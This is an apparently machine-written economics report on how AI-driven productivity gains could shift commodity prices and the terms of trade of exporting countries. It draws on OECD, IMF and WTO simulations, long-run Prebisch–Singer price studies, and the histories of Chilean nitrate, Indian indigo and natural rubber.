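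Prices fall most in the industries that AI helps most, such as finance and telecommunications, and least in farming, fishing, construction and textiles. In mining, prices fall by more than productivity rises because buyers switch easily between suppliers of the same mineral, so the producers whose costs fall most pull the price down for everyone.

To illustrate this pattern, suppose that over ten years crop prices fall by 1 per cent, mineral prices by 3 per cent, manufactures by 2 per cent and business services by 10 per cent. A country whose import spending is 90 per cent on manufactures and 10 per cent on services then pays 2.8 per cent less for its imports. If it exports crops, its terms of trade improve by 1.9 per cent, which is worth about 0.6 per cent of GDP when exports are 30 per cent of GDP. If it exports minerals, its terms of trade worsen by only 0.2 per cent.

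The crop exporter's gain depends partly on the model's assumption that households keep the same budget shares as they get richer, which makes the income elasticity (e in the price equation) 1 for every product. If AI raises world income by 5 per cent over the decade and farm productivity by 1 per cent, demand for crops at constant relative prices grows by 4 percentage points more than supply. With an income elasticity of 0.5, which is more realistic for staple foods, the gap would be only 1.5 percentage points, removing more than half of the upward pressure on the relative price of crops.

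Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI lets firms use less labour and capital per unit of output, but not less material, so resource saving (r) is zero in their model. This excludes the kind of innovation that hurts resource exporters in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

The simulated fall in mineral prices is probably too large because the model leaves out ore deposits. Its mines use only labour, equipment and purchased inputs, so deposits don't limit how much the most productive mines can expand. In an actual copper market, the price has to cover the costs of the most expensive mine whose output buyers still need. If AI doesn't lower that mine's costs, savings at other mines mostly raise their profits, and the price may barely fall.

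### When one country does not adopt AI

Filippucci and colleagues also simulated one country at a time going without AI while all the others adopted it. Income in the median OECD country grew faster than it would have if no country had adopted AI, but only by about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3 per cent over the decade. Imports became cheaper, but the country's firms lost sales to more productive rivals at home and abroad, and in most countries these losses almost cancelled the benefit.

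The losses were especially large in countries that specialise in what AI helps most, at about 0.2 points a year in Britain, which sells financial services, and Israel, which sells information technology. They were also large in Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia, because buyers of fuels and minerals can easily switch suppliers. Filippucci and colleagues count these losses separately from the benefit of cheaper imports, so the losses do not imply that the three commodity exporters ended up poorer than they would have been without AI.

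The size of such a loss depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. If rivals cut their prices by 3 per cent and an exporter doesn't, its sales fall by about 4 per cent relative to theirs at an elasticity of 1.5, and by about a quarter at an elasticity of 10. A copper mine has to accept the world price, so if that price falls by 3 per cent, the mine earns 3 per cent less per tonne while its costs stay the same.

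A crop exporter without AI has less to lose in this simulation, because AI hardly reduces its rivals' costs. But the exposure scores count only tasks that language models can speed up, alone or with additional software, and Filippucci and colleagues deliberately left out robots. If AI-controlled machines could weed and pick crops cheaply, crop exporters that could not afford them would be in the same position as the copper mine.

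For minerals, the test is probably too harsh, because it assumes that only one country at a time adopts AI late. If Zambia, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo all adopt it late, much of the world's copper will still come from mines without AI, and the price will fall by less than if Zambia lagged alone.

Late adopters may also learn from their suppliers. In a further simulation, firms adopt AI faster if they buy inputs from countries with more of it. With strong learning, the projected income gains triple for Mexico and rise by 40 to 90 per cent for Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Filippucci and colleagues chose the strength of learning in this version so that Latin American adoption would grow as much as it does in the slowest European countries, but it is about six times what studies of patents suggest. At the strength those studies suggest, the additional gains are modest.

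### The IMF's simulation and the exchange rate

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used an IMF model that has far fewer industries but follows investment, inflation and central bank policy from year to year. A region's productivity gain is proportional to the share of its workers in jobs exposed to AI times an index of how well prepared it is in skills, digital infrastructure, innovation and regulation. Total factor productivity in the United States rises by 1.5 per cent over ten years in the low scenario and 4.3 per cent in the high one. The table shows how much AI raises each region's GDP after ten years, in per cent.

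| Region | Members include | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Other advanced economies | Australia, Japan, Saudi Arabia | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| European Union and Switzerland | Germany, Poland | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| China | | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | Chile, South Africa, Türkiye | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia and Russia | India, Kazakhstan | 1.0 | 3.0 |
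| Low-income countries | Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rest of the world | Qatar, Zambia | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Cerutti and colleagues also simulated limited access to AI, for instance because of export controls on advanced chips. They halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. GDP gains in these countries then fell by about 1 percentage point on average, and the United States gained more than three times as much as the low-income countries. In another scenario, emerging and low-income countries became as well prepared for AI as the best-prepared in their own group, which closed less than half of the gap.

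All these figures are for GDP, and they are little guide to commodity prices because the model has only three sectors. Farms, mines, freight, hotels and most factories share a single "tradable" sector, so a region's crops cannot become cheaper relative to its own machinery. The low-income group also averages together clothing, cocoa and oil exporters, whose terms of trade could easily move in different directions.

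The productivity formula still implies unequal gains for producers. In the tradable sector, 17 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in highly exposed jobs, against 43 per cent in the United States, and the preparedness scores are 0.35 and 0.77 respectively. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives the farms, mines and factories of low-income countries about 18 per cent of the productivity gain of their American counterparts, or 9 per cent with limited access. If American and African farms sold identical wheat, the price would fall mostly because of American gains, and African farmers would have almost no cost savings to offset the fall. The model softens this competition by treating each region's tradables as a distinct product, with an elasticity of substitution of only 1.5. That elasticity may be reasonable for machinery but is far too low for most metals and grains.

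In the simulation, AI also made the dollar fall slightly in real terms, most of all against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. But fast productivity growth usually makes a country's currency rise in real terms, through the Balassa–Samuelson effect. Factories that become more productive pay higher wages, and schools and hairdressers have to match those wages and raise their prices, which makes the country more expensive compared with others.

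Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity more in services that do not cross borders, such as education and health care, than in tradable industries on average, and they describe the result as an inverse Balassa–Samuelson effect. For example, if AI raises productivity by 5 per cent in American non-tradable services and 2 per cent in tradable goods, and world markets fix the prices of tradable goods, competition for workers raises all wages by about 2 per cent and the price of the services falls by about 3 per cent. Non-tradables make up 68 per cent of American output, so the overall price level falls by about 2 per cent relative to countries without AI.

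In this example the dollar has depreciated in real terms, but no country's terms of trade have changed because the prices of traded goods are the same, and a copper exporter does not benefit from cheaper hospital care in Ohio. In the simulation the dollar falls somewhat further, because American exporters have to pay higher wages and still compete abroad. This further fall may make American goods cheaper for other countries, but Cerutti and colleagues report exchange rates and current accounts, not the terms of trade.

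### Robots and exporters of unskilled labour

An earlier model, also from the IMF, includes a lasting terms-of-trade loss. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, study a rich and a developing country that produce with labour, capital and robots. They represent the AI revolution as a rise in the productivity of robots, a term they use broadly for new technologies that replace workers. The IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020) describes three channels through which higher robot productivity widens the income gap.

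Firms in the rich country gain more when robots improve, partly because higher wages have already led them to use more robots. If robots account for 10 per cent of production costs in the rich country and 2 per cent in the developing one, a 20 per cent rise in robot productivity adds about 2 per cent to output in the first and 0.4 per cent in the second.

The second channel is investment. Better robots raise the return on robots and on the ordinary machinery used with them, especially in the rich country. Capital flows there, and GDP in the developing country falls for a time.

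The third channel, the terms of trade, appears in an extended version of the model in which robots replace only unskilled workers. The developing country has relatively many such workers and specialises in goods that need them. As robots make these goods cheaper to produce, the price of its exports falls relative to the price of its imports. Alonso and colleagues find that its terms of trade, and therefore its GDP, may decline permanently.

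This result fits a country that exports clothing much better than one that exports oil, because the price of a shirt consists largely of wages and materials. The model has no natural resources. When Korinek and Stiglitz added them to a similar model, automation raised the price of the resource. Cocoa and tea fall in between. Manual work makes up much of their cost, so picking robots would lower their prices, but they grow only in certain climates, so robots could not move their production to most rich countries.

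The two IMF models also differ on capital flows. In Alonso and colleagues' model, capital moves from the developing country to the rich one. In Cerutti and colleagues' simulation, the current accounts of advanced economies improve moderately, because the weaker dollar raises net exports by more than the AI investment boom raises borrowing from abroad. Advanced economies would then, on balance, lend more to the rest of the world or borrow less from it. For a country that needs foreign money to open a mine, this difference may matter more than a 1 or 2 per cent change in its export price.

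### The WTO's projections to 2040

Filippucci and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI makes trade itself cheaper, for example by translating contracts or helping exporters comply with foreign rules. Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) include this effect and project that the value of world trade in 2040 will be 34 to 37 per cent higher than it would be without AI, depending on how far poorer economies catch up in technology (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, 2025). They attribute the increase to lower trade costs, rapid growth in tradable AI services and larger productivity gains in the industries that trade most.

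Lower trade costs can improve the terms of trade of both sides at once. Suppose a tonne of cocoa sells for $5,000 in Rotterdam and freight, insurance and paperwork cost $500, so the exporting country receives $4,500. If AI reduces these costs by a fifth and the Rotterdam price stays the same, the exporter receives $4,600, or 2.2 per cent more. Its imports also cost less. In practice the Rotterdam price would fall a little as exporters sold more, so buyers would get part of the saving.

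However, trade in AI services can grow a lot without people buying more commodities such as cocoa, so the rise in the value of world trade does not show how the relative price of commodities changes.

The WTO's projections for poor countries are higher than the IMF's. According to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025), the WTO expects AI to raise incomes in low-income economies by up to 15 per cent by 2040 if they catch up in technology and infrastructure, and by 8 per cent if they do not. Even the lower figure is about three times the 2.7 per cent gain in the IMF's high scenario for low-income countries. The WTO's horizon is about five years longer, but this explains only part of the difference. Forecasters evidently do not agree on how much AI will add to growth in these countries, let alone on how it will affect their export prices.

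### From small gains to transformative AI

In the IMF's high scenario, AI makes the world economy nearly 4 per cent larger after ten years. Growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 3 would make it 93 per cent larger over the same period. The exposure scores behind Filippucci and colleagues' estimated gains date from 2023, and language models have become much more capable since then.

The simulated price changes cannot simply be scaled up for transformative AI, partly because the choice of elasticities could then matter more. Filippucci and colleagues found that this choice hardly affects their central results, because every country gains something from AI and trade patterns shift little, but they add that it can matter when productivity gains differ more sharply between countries. If productivity doubled in one country and barely changed in another, results would depend on elasticities that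 economists have estimated from much smaller changes in prices.

The OECD and IMF simulations leave out natural resources, which also matters more at that scale because it rules out the steep rise in resource prices that Korinek and Suh's model produces. Filippucci and colleagues also leave out the production of AI itself, so their simulation includes no copper or electricity for data centres.

The ten-year horizon makes late adopters look worse off than they would be later. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption eventually levels off at 80 per cent of firms in every country. In their fast scenario, adoption rises over ten years from about 6 to 63 per cent in the United States and from about 1 to 29 per cent in Chile, so the gap widens from 5 to 34 percentage points. Chile then catches up as American adoption nears 80 per cent. On these assumptions, much of the disadvantage of a country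 like Chile would be temporary, although it could lose customers and investment in the meantime.

There are few results for the poorest exporters. Filippucci and colleagues' model includes Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Senegal, but they publish results only for OECD and G20 countries, because their estimates for the others are too rough. Countries without their own input–output table, such as Zambia, are part of the rest of the world, which gets productivity gains from the bottom tenth of the range. The OECD's tables also combine crops with livestock and forestry, and put all minerals other than fuels into one industry, so no simulation that uses them can show the price of copper rising while the price of iron ore falls.

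## Commodity prices since the seventeenth century

Historical price records list each commodity separately, and a few go back to 1650. Since 1950, economists have used them mostly to test the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis.

### The two mechanisms of 1950

Most nineteenth-century economists expected commodities to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill reasoned that farms and mines would have to use ever poorer land and ore while factories became more productive. In 1950 Raúl Prebisch, who directed the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, and Hans Singer, a UN economist, independently predicted the reverse. They inferred from British trade statistics that commodity prices had been falling relative to those of manufactured goods for about half a century.

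*Revisiting Prebisch–Singer* (Hallam 2018), a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, notes that Prebisch and Singer agreed on the prediction but explained it differently. Singer's explanation is about demand. Food sales grow more slowly than income (Engel's law), and manufacturers develop synthetic substitutes for raw materials. Buyers also respond weakly to price, so a larger harvest lowers the price a lot and raises sales only a little. In the price equation, these effects correspond to a low income elasticity e, positive resource saving r and a small demand response d.

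Prebisch's explanation is about who keeps the gains from higher productivity. Suppose a tractor factory and a cocoa farm both halve the labour they need per unit. The factory has few competitors and its workers have a strong union, so profits and wages rise and the tractor costs as much as before. Cocoa farmers compete with each other, and plentiful rural labour keeps wages low, so the price of cocoa falls by up to half. A tractor then exchanges for up to twice as many sacks of cocoa. In a slump, firms and unions in the industrial countries defend their profits and wages, so commodity prices fall instead.

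Grilli and Yang (1988) point out in *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade* that firms with few competitors often innovate faster, so their output may also grow faster, which pushes their prices down. This weakens the second argument, because market power alone does not determine which way relative prices move.

Growth from AI would again raise demand for staple foods more slowly than income, because Engel's law holds whatever the source of the growth. AI could also speed up the search for synthetic substitutes. It is much less clear that Singer's argument extends to copper or lithium, which people buy mainly as parts of machines and buildings.

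AI would repeat Prebisch's mechanism only in part. AI suppliers with few rivals could keep productivity gains as profits, but the gains in wages depended on scarce, well-organised workers, and AI that replaces workers would weaken their position. A cocoa exporter's imports stay expensive whether American productivity gains end up as wages or as profits. In the exporting countries, AI could make labour even more plentiful. Clothing workers who lost their jobs to machines would compete for work on plantations and keep the labour cost of cocoa low.

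### The trend since 1900

Grilli and Yang built the data set that most later tests have used. It combines the world prices of 24 non-fuel commodities from 1900 to 1986, weighted by each commodity's share of world exports in the late 1970s. They divided this index by the export prices of manufactures from industrial countries and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio fell by 0.59 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the whole period. The fall was 0.57 per cent a year when they used the domestic prices of American manufactures instead, and 0.52 per cent when they added coal and oil. Prebisch's figures, for 1876 to 1938, imply a fall of 0.95 per cent a year.

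The table shows how such rates compound for an exporter that ships the same tonnage every year and spends the proceeds on manufactures.

| Yearly trend | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | −5% | −12% | −22% |
| −1% | −10% | −22% | −39% |

If commodity prices fall relative to import prices by 0.5 per cent a year, an exporter would have to ship 28 per cent more after 50 years to pay for the same imports, or 65 per cent more if they fall by 1 per cent a year. For a country whose exports are 30 per cent of GDP, these declines reduce real income growth by 0.15 and 0.3 percentage points a year, a serious loss for an economy that grows by only half a per cent a year.

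Few countries match this example exactly, because they also export some manufactures and import some commodities. Grilli and Yang found that between 1953 and 1983 each 1 per cent fall in the relative price of non-fuel commodities went with a fall of only 0.28 per cent in the terms of trade of developing countries that did not export oil. For Africa the figure was 0.40 per cent. South Korea, which by then exported mainly manufactures, gained when commodity prices fell. At the rate of 0.28, a 40 per cent fall in relative commodity prices lowers the terms of trade by about 11 per cent. The effect was probably larger early in the twentieth century, when these countries exported fewer manufactures.

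Cashin and McDermott (2002), in *The Long-Run Behavior of Commodity Prices*, studied *The Economist*'s index of industrial commodity prices from 1862 to 1999. They estimated that prices fell by about 1 per cent a year, or roughly three-quarters over the whole period. A 2001 version of the paper put the rate at 1.3 per cent. They found little sign that the trend had changed, but considered it of little practical importance for policy because ordinary price swings are much larger.

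### Crops, metals and fuels

The average includes some commodities whose prices rose relative to manufactures and others whose prices fell. In Grilli and Yang's data, the relative prices of metals and of non-food raw materials such as cotton and rubber each fell by about 0.8 per cent a year, and those of cereals fell by 0.7 per cent. The relative price of coffee, cocoa and tea as a group rose by 0.6 per cent a year. Only developing countries export these three, and most developing countries import cereals, so they benefited from both the rise in beverage prices and the fall in cereal prices.

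Raw material prices fell most after the mid-1950s, when synthetic rubber and fibres made from petroleum replaced natural materials in much of their market. This is the clearest historical case of resource-saving technology lowering an exporter's price. The two oil shocks of the 1970s made synthetics more expensive to produce but did not reverse the decline.

The relative price of metals fell by 1.7 per cent a year until about 1941 and then rose by 0.5 per cent a year until 1986. Grilli and Yang offer two explanations. One is that a handful of multinational companies controlled much of the mining and smelting, which let them keep the gains from better technology for some decades. The other is that better technology may have outpaced the decline in ore quality in the first half of the twentieth century but not in the second. AI could offset poorer ore by improving prospecting and drilling,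 but this would not restore a cartel.

Other economists have tested commodities one at a time, and their results vary widely. Hallam's review includes a study by Cuddington of 26 commodities from 1900 to 1983, which found falling price trends in five, rising trends in five and no trend in 16. León and Soto extended the data to 1992, which added the price slump of the 1980s, and found falling trends in 17 of 24 commodities. Balagtas and Holt, who allowed for gradual shifts in price behaviour, found a lasting decline only for wool.

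Longer price series have not settled the disagreement. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010), in *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, assembled prices for 25 commodities, some going back to the seventeenth century, and found a significant downward trend in eleven, over either the whole period or part of it. Arezki, Hadri and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis since 1650*, looked for years when each price's behaviour changed and fitted a separate trend to each period between them. According to Hallam, half of their trends for 1900 to 2005 were significantly downward, a quarter were significantly upward and the rest showed no clear direction. Seventeenth-century goods and price records also may not be comparable with modern ones.

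A model by Deaton and Laroque, which Hallam describes, is one explanation for why some commodity prices have no long-run trend. Poor countries can expand tropical crops at a constant cost as long as plenty of workers are available at a constant low wage, so the price fluctuates around that cost. In this model, AI would lower the price of cocoa only by lowering the cost of growing it, and extra demand from a richer world would raise the price only until farmers had planted more trees.

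*From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2017) covers the prices of 40 commodities between 1850 and 2015, adjusted for American consumer prices. Grains and soft commodities, such as cotton, sugar and coffee, fell in price from 1900. Oil, natural gas and precious metals rose. Among other minerals, copper, nickel and potash rose from 1950, while aluminium, iron ore and lead fell from 1900. The average of the 40 prices, weighted by the value of world production in 1975, rose by 0.18 per cent a year from 1900 and by 0.45 per cent a year from 1950.

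Jacks's trend thus has the opposite sign to Cashin and McDermott's, mainly because their indices cover different commodities and weight them differently. Cashin and McDermott use *The Economist*'s index, which contains metals and soft commodities but no energy and is weighted by world imports. In Jacks's index, petroleum alone has a weight of 24 per cent. Neither index is a good guide to a particular country's prospects. Prices have trended upward for oil exporters and downward for cotton exporters, while the trend for copper exporters depends on the starting year.

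Keller's series, the newest, uses customs records to calculate price changes for several broad groups of goods from 1962 to 2025. Farm prices rose slightly more than the prices of manufactures, mining prices rose somewhat less, and fuel prices rose far more. Relative to manufactures, the benchmark Prebisch and Singer used, farm and mining exporters have therefore lost little or nothing since 1962. Mining prices lagged behind prices in the world economy as a whole, presumably because services, which make up much of GDP, have become more expensive relative to goods. AI could reverse that trend if it made services cheap, and the choice between manufactures and services as the benchmark would then matter much more than it has so far.

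### Disputes about the measurements

#### Better machines at higher prices

Wheat has changed little since 1900, but lorries have improved. If the price of a lorry doubles because it carries twice the load, and the price of wheat stays the same, the wheat farmer has lost nothing, but the recorded terms of trade halve. Grilli and Yang report an estimate by Kravis and Lipsey that better quality accounted for about a quarter of the recorded rise in the price of American machinery and transport equipment between 1953 and 1976.

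Kravis and Lipsey also built an index of manufactures prices from actual prices instead of customs values. It rose by 127 per cent between 1953 and 1977, against 153 per cent for the UN index that Grilli and Yang used. The gap is about 0.45 percentage points a year, or three-quarters of the downward trend. However, most of it arose after 1972, when exchange rates were in turmoil. Until then it was under 0.2 points a year. Grilli and Yang therefore accept that changes in quality exaggerate the decline, but not that they account for all of it. *Quality Change and other Influences on Measures of Export Prices* also found that the treatment of quality affects the measured trend more than the choice of base year or country weights.

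AI would make this problem worse. If a clinic in Ghana pays the same subscription as before for software that can now do ten times as much, the recorded import price doesn't change. Statistics could then show stagnant or worsening terms of trade for a cocoa exporter whose exports buy far more than they used to.

#### Cheaper shipping

Import statistics usually include freight and insurance, and export statistics usually don't. Suppose a sack of coffee sells for $100 in London, of which $25 is freight. If the freight cost halves and the planter still receives $75, the London price falls to $87.50. A statistician who measures the planter's terms of trade by the British import price will record a 12.5 per cent loss, although the planter has lost nothing. Prebisch and Singer used British data, so falling freight costs could have produced part of the decline they saw. In Keller's data, import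 and export prices diverge over the decades. Keller attributes this to cheaper transport and therefore prefers export prices for farm goods and manufactures. AI that reduced the cost of shipping and paperwork would cause the same distortion in any series that relied on import prices.

#### One bad year or a lasting trend

The price of commodities relative to manufactures fell 40 per cent between 1920 and 1921, according to Grilli and Yang's annual figures. Their trend line takes 86 years to fall as much. A researcher who compared 1921 with 1985 would have found a decline of only 5 per cent, but the relative price fell another 19 per cent in 1986.

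Grilli and Yang tested for a break in 1921 and concluded that there was no clear one. Yet they estimate in their appendix that relative commodity prices rose by 1.3 per cent a year until 1920 and fell by only about 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. Hallam reports that Cuddington and Urzúa, who applied newer methods to the same index, found a single drop in 1921 and no significant trend before or after it. A steady decline is a reason to expect further decline, but a collapse after the First World War is of little use in forecasting the next fifty years, unless such collapses keep happening and prices never fully recover.

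Grilli and Yang checked whether 1900 was an unusual starting point. Two older indexes, which go back to 1870, showed similar rates of decline, about half a per cent a year, for the last decades of the nineteenth century.

#### Whether shocks fade

Some of the disagreement comes from how economists model prices. A price may fluctuate around a trend line and return to it after every shock, or it may follow a random walk, in which each year's price is last year's price plus an unpredictable change, so shocks have permanent effects. A random walk can fall for decades by chance, and a straight line fitted to it will often show a statistically significant trend even though there is no underlying trend. Even with a century of data, it is hard to tell statistically whether a price follows a random walk or returns to a trend line.

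Cashin, Liang and McDermott, in *How Persistent Are Shocks to World Commodity Prices?*, examined monthly prices from 1957 to 1998 and found that shocks typically last a long time. In a companion article, *Do Commodity Price Shocks Last Too Long for Stabilization Schemes to Work?* (1999), they found that half of a shock disappeared in less than five years for only 17 of 44 commodities. It took longer for another 17, and for the remaining ten the shock was permanent. A government can smooth out a two-year shock by saving part of its income in good years to spend in bad ones, but it cannot do this with a shock that lasts twenty years. If AI moves a price, nobody will know at first how long the change will last.

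### Long price cycles

Jacks used a statistical filter to separate each price into a trend, swings of 20 to 70 years and shorter movements. The 40 commodities had 91 complete long cycles in which the price rose at least 20 per cent above its trend. Most peaked 20 to 50 per cent above trend, 10 to 20 years after they began, and most ended within 35 years.

Such cycles start when a large economy industrialises and its cities grow faster than mines and wells can expand. This happened in the United States in the late nineteenth century, in Europe and Japan after 1945, and in China around 2000. High prices then fund exploration, new mines and better technology, and prices fall back to their trend or below. Half of the 40 commodities entered an upswing between 1994 and 1999. Jacks therefore warns against reading the later price rises as a new long-run trend, since they partly made up for unusually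 low prices around 2000.

The word "cycle" suggests more regularity than there is, as Jacks acknowledges. This kind of filter will extract long swings from any series, even a purely random one, and only a few such swings fit into 165 years. The 91 cycles are also not independent observations, because many commodities rose and fell together. The size of the swings is well documented, however, and large compared with the trend. A price that starts 40 per cent above trend and returns to it over 20 years falls by about 1.7 per cent a year, faster than any of the long-run trends estimated for commodities as a whole.

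Shorter movements are larger still. Jacks counted 326 booms and 276 busts, most of which lasted a year or less. Most booms raised prices by 25 to 75 per cent, and most busts lowered them by 15 to 30 per cent. Cashin, McDermott and Scott (2002), in *Booms and slumps in world commodity prices*, found that slumps last longer than booms for most commodities, and that a slump is no more likely to end after three years than after one. A finance minister therefore cannot assume that a long slump is about to end.

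An AI boom that needed a lot of copper could thus keep copper prices well above their long-run trend for a decade or more without changing the trend. A copper exporter would be too optimistic if it judged its prospects by the first ten years, but planning by the trend alone would mean missing what may be its best chance in a generation to pay for schools and power stations.

### Faster growth and the old trend

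Commodity prices have fallen faster as world economic growth has sped up. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates*, combined commodity prices into one index and found a downward trend with several breaks. In an earlier version, they divided the record into four periods, 1650–1820, 1821–1872, 1873–1946 and 1947–2010, and found that the decline mostly sped up from one period to the next. They think technology explains this pattern, and they find that commodity prices and world GDP have trended in opposite directions.

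The price equation produces this pattern when supply technology keeps pace with income and the income elasticity is below 1. It is also the only part of the long record that covers a large acceleration in growth, so it is the closest thing to a precedent for transformative AI. But four periods are very few observations, and the index averages commodities that have behaved quite differently.

The measured price trends also reflect a small gap between supply growth and demand growth, both of which are much larger than the gap itself. If the price responses d and u add up to 0.5, as in the earlier examples, a price fall of 0.6 per cent a year means that supply would have grown only 0.3 percentage points a year faster than demand at constant prices. AI that added 0.3 points to yearly demand growth would stop the decline, and the same addition to supply growth would double its rate. Past trends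 are therefore a weak guide to future prices if AI changes either supply or demand growth even modestly.

Past data give the strongest reason to expect falling relative prices for grains and for raw materials that industry can synthesise. They suggest rising relative prices for oil and precious metals, although AI might help to find substitutes for oil, as chemists once did for rubber. The price trends of copper, coffee and cocoa have changed direction at least once since 1900. Coffee and cocoa prices rose relative to those of manufactures for most of the twentieth century and then slumped from the 1980s, so a forecast that extrapolated their trend in 1975 would have missed the slump and encouraged Ghana and Ethiopia to plant more.

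## Past technology shocks and demand booms

The few years in which a new technology or a new customer transformed a market come closest to an experiment on what AI might do to commodity exporters. A century-long trend averages those years with quiet decades. Chemists in rich countries learned to synthesize nitrate, indigo and rubber, which raised resource saving (r) in the price equation. Factories in Britain, and much later in China, greatly increased demand for raw materials.

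### Chilean nitrate

Chile took the nitrate deposits of the Atacama Desert from Peru and Bolivia in the 1880s, which gave it nearly the whole world supply. Farmers used nitrate as fertiliser and armies turned it into explosives. By 1913 nitrate made up 71.3 per cent of Chile's exports (Harris 2024).

Shortly before the First World War, German chemists made it economical to produce ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Another process turned the ammonia into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. The war sped up the building of synthetic plants by cutting Germany off from Chilean nitrate, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. Chile's share of world fertiliser output fell from 54.7 per cent in 1913 to 23.9 per cent in 1922, as González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios (2016) show in *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile*.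 Wartime orders for explosives hid the loss for a while, but Chile's nitrate exports fell by 69 per cent between 1918 and 1919. The price of nitrate reached $86.50 a tonne in 1920, but from 1922 it never again rose above $50.

Chile's nitrate industry finally collapsed in the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1932 the volume of nitrate exports fell by 92 per cent, and by 1933 the industry employed 86 per cent fewer workers than in 1928. Rodríguez-Morales (2026), in *The Structural Transformation of Chile's Industrial Sector After the Nitrate Collapse*, also puts the fall in price at more than 90 per cent. A fall that large from late-1920s prices would have left nitrate at less than $5 a tonne, a small fraction of production costs, so the figure may describe exports instead.

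Nobody has separated the effect of synthetic nitrate from the effect of the Depression. Income per person fell by 47 per cent in Chile between 1929 and 1932, compared with 29 per cent in the United States, and Chile's copper sales also fell. González Miranda and colleagues date the nitrate industry's decline from 1919, ten years before the Depression, which suggests that synthetic nitrate caused it. But they also describe 1929 as an exceptionally good year for nitrate. Without the Depression, the industry would probably have shrunk over decades.

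Alejandro Bertrand, a nitrate expert, published warnings about Chile's industry from 1910 onwards, but critics dismissed them as exaggerated. The average nitrate content of the ore fell from 26 per cent in 1903 to 14.9 per cent in 1930, and most companies kept an extraction process that could not handle poor ore. In *Export Tariff, Welfare and Public Finance*, Lüders and Wagner blame the export duty, which Chile had set when it had a near-monopoly. Nitrate duties supplied about half of government revenue in 1917, so the treasury had a strong reason to resist a cut. Harris doubts that lower duties would have saved the industry, because its owners had invested little for twenty years and might have kept the money. Chile finally replaced the duty, worth $30 million a year, with a half share in a nitrate trust, which was to cut prices to compete with synthetic producers (TIME's *Business & Finance*).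 The trust lasted until 1933.

The collapse affected Chile's provinces differently. Rodríguez-Morales compared industry in the affected provinces between 1909 and 1951 with a weighted mix of other provinces that had developed similarly before the collapse. In Santiago and Valparaíso, where the nitrate companies had their offices and banks, industrial production, wages and assets rose to between 2.7 and 7.4 times the level of the comparison group. In the nitrate provinces of the north, industry stagnated and became less diverse. Unlike managers and capital, nitrate miners and their equipment could not move into textiles and chemicals, although copper mining took in some of them.

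These estimates are probably too high, because no mix of smaller provinces closely resembles Santiago. A second statistical method gives an effect half as large on an overall index of industrial scale. Industrial growth also doesn't mean that Chileans were better off. Imports had fallen sharply because Chile lacked foreign currency, so some of the new factories made goods that the country could no longer afford to buy abroad.

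### Indian indigo

In 1880, Adolf Baeyer first synthesised indigo, the blue dye that British planters grew in India. Two German companies took until 1897 to find a profitable process (Macmillan's *Global Trade*). One of them, BASF, worked on it for 17 years and spent 18 million gold marks, more than its share capital at the time (BASF's *Who we are*).

Indian producers cut their prices sharply, but this did not help. *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* describes how they also paid for scientific experiments and advertised the colour and potency of the plant dye. By about 1904 the price of Bengal indigo had fallen to a third of its earlier level, according to *The Chemical Era*, and Silhouettes Costumes puts world output of plant indigo at 19,000 tons in 1897 and 1,000 tons in 1914. These figures are rough because both websites are weak sources for trade statistics, but historians agree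 that synthetic indigo had almost entirely replaced the plant dye in textiles by the end of the First World War.

Blue jeans revived demand for indigo in the 1960s, and factories made about 50,000 tons of the dye in 2011, far more than planters ever grew. Demand for a final product can therefore boom while the original exporters get nothing. India as a whole was much less exposed than Chile, because indigo was only a small part of India's exports.

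### Natural rubber

Wild rubber from the Amazon supplied most of the market until planters in British and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia brought large plantations into production. Prices plummeted after 1910, and Brazil could not match the plantations' costs (*The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930*). World demand was growing fast, but Brazil's rivals got the better supply technology. Brazil was in the position of the hypothetical mining country that gets no new technology while other mining countries do.

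Synthetic rubber became a major competitor to plantation rubber after Japan entered the Second World War and cut the United States and Western Europe off from Asian rubber. It had supplied about 2 per cent of the world market before the war. The US government took control of about 51 factories, and by 1945 synthetic output exceeded 830,000 tonnes a year, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). By the mid-1950s Americans used almost as much synthetic rubber as natural.

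Yet sales of natural rubber kept growing. The World Bank's *An Econometric Model of The World Rubber Economy* finds that world consumption rose by 3.3 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, compared with 9.3 per cent for synthetics. Natural rubber's market share fell from 57.3 per cent in the early 1950s to 32.7 per cent in the early 1970s. Its price trended downward, and Tan, who modelled both markets, attributes the decline before 1973 mainly to cheaper synthetics. Growers' earnings could rise only if the price fell by less than 3.3 per cent a year. A 1964 newspaper report, *Economic Crisis Looming For Rubber Producers*, described small farmers whose ability to buy the few necessities of life depended on the size of the loss.

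### Why rubber kept a market

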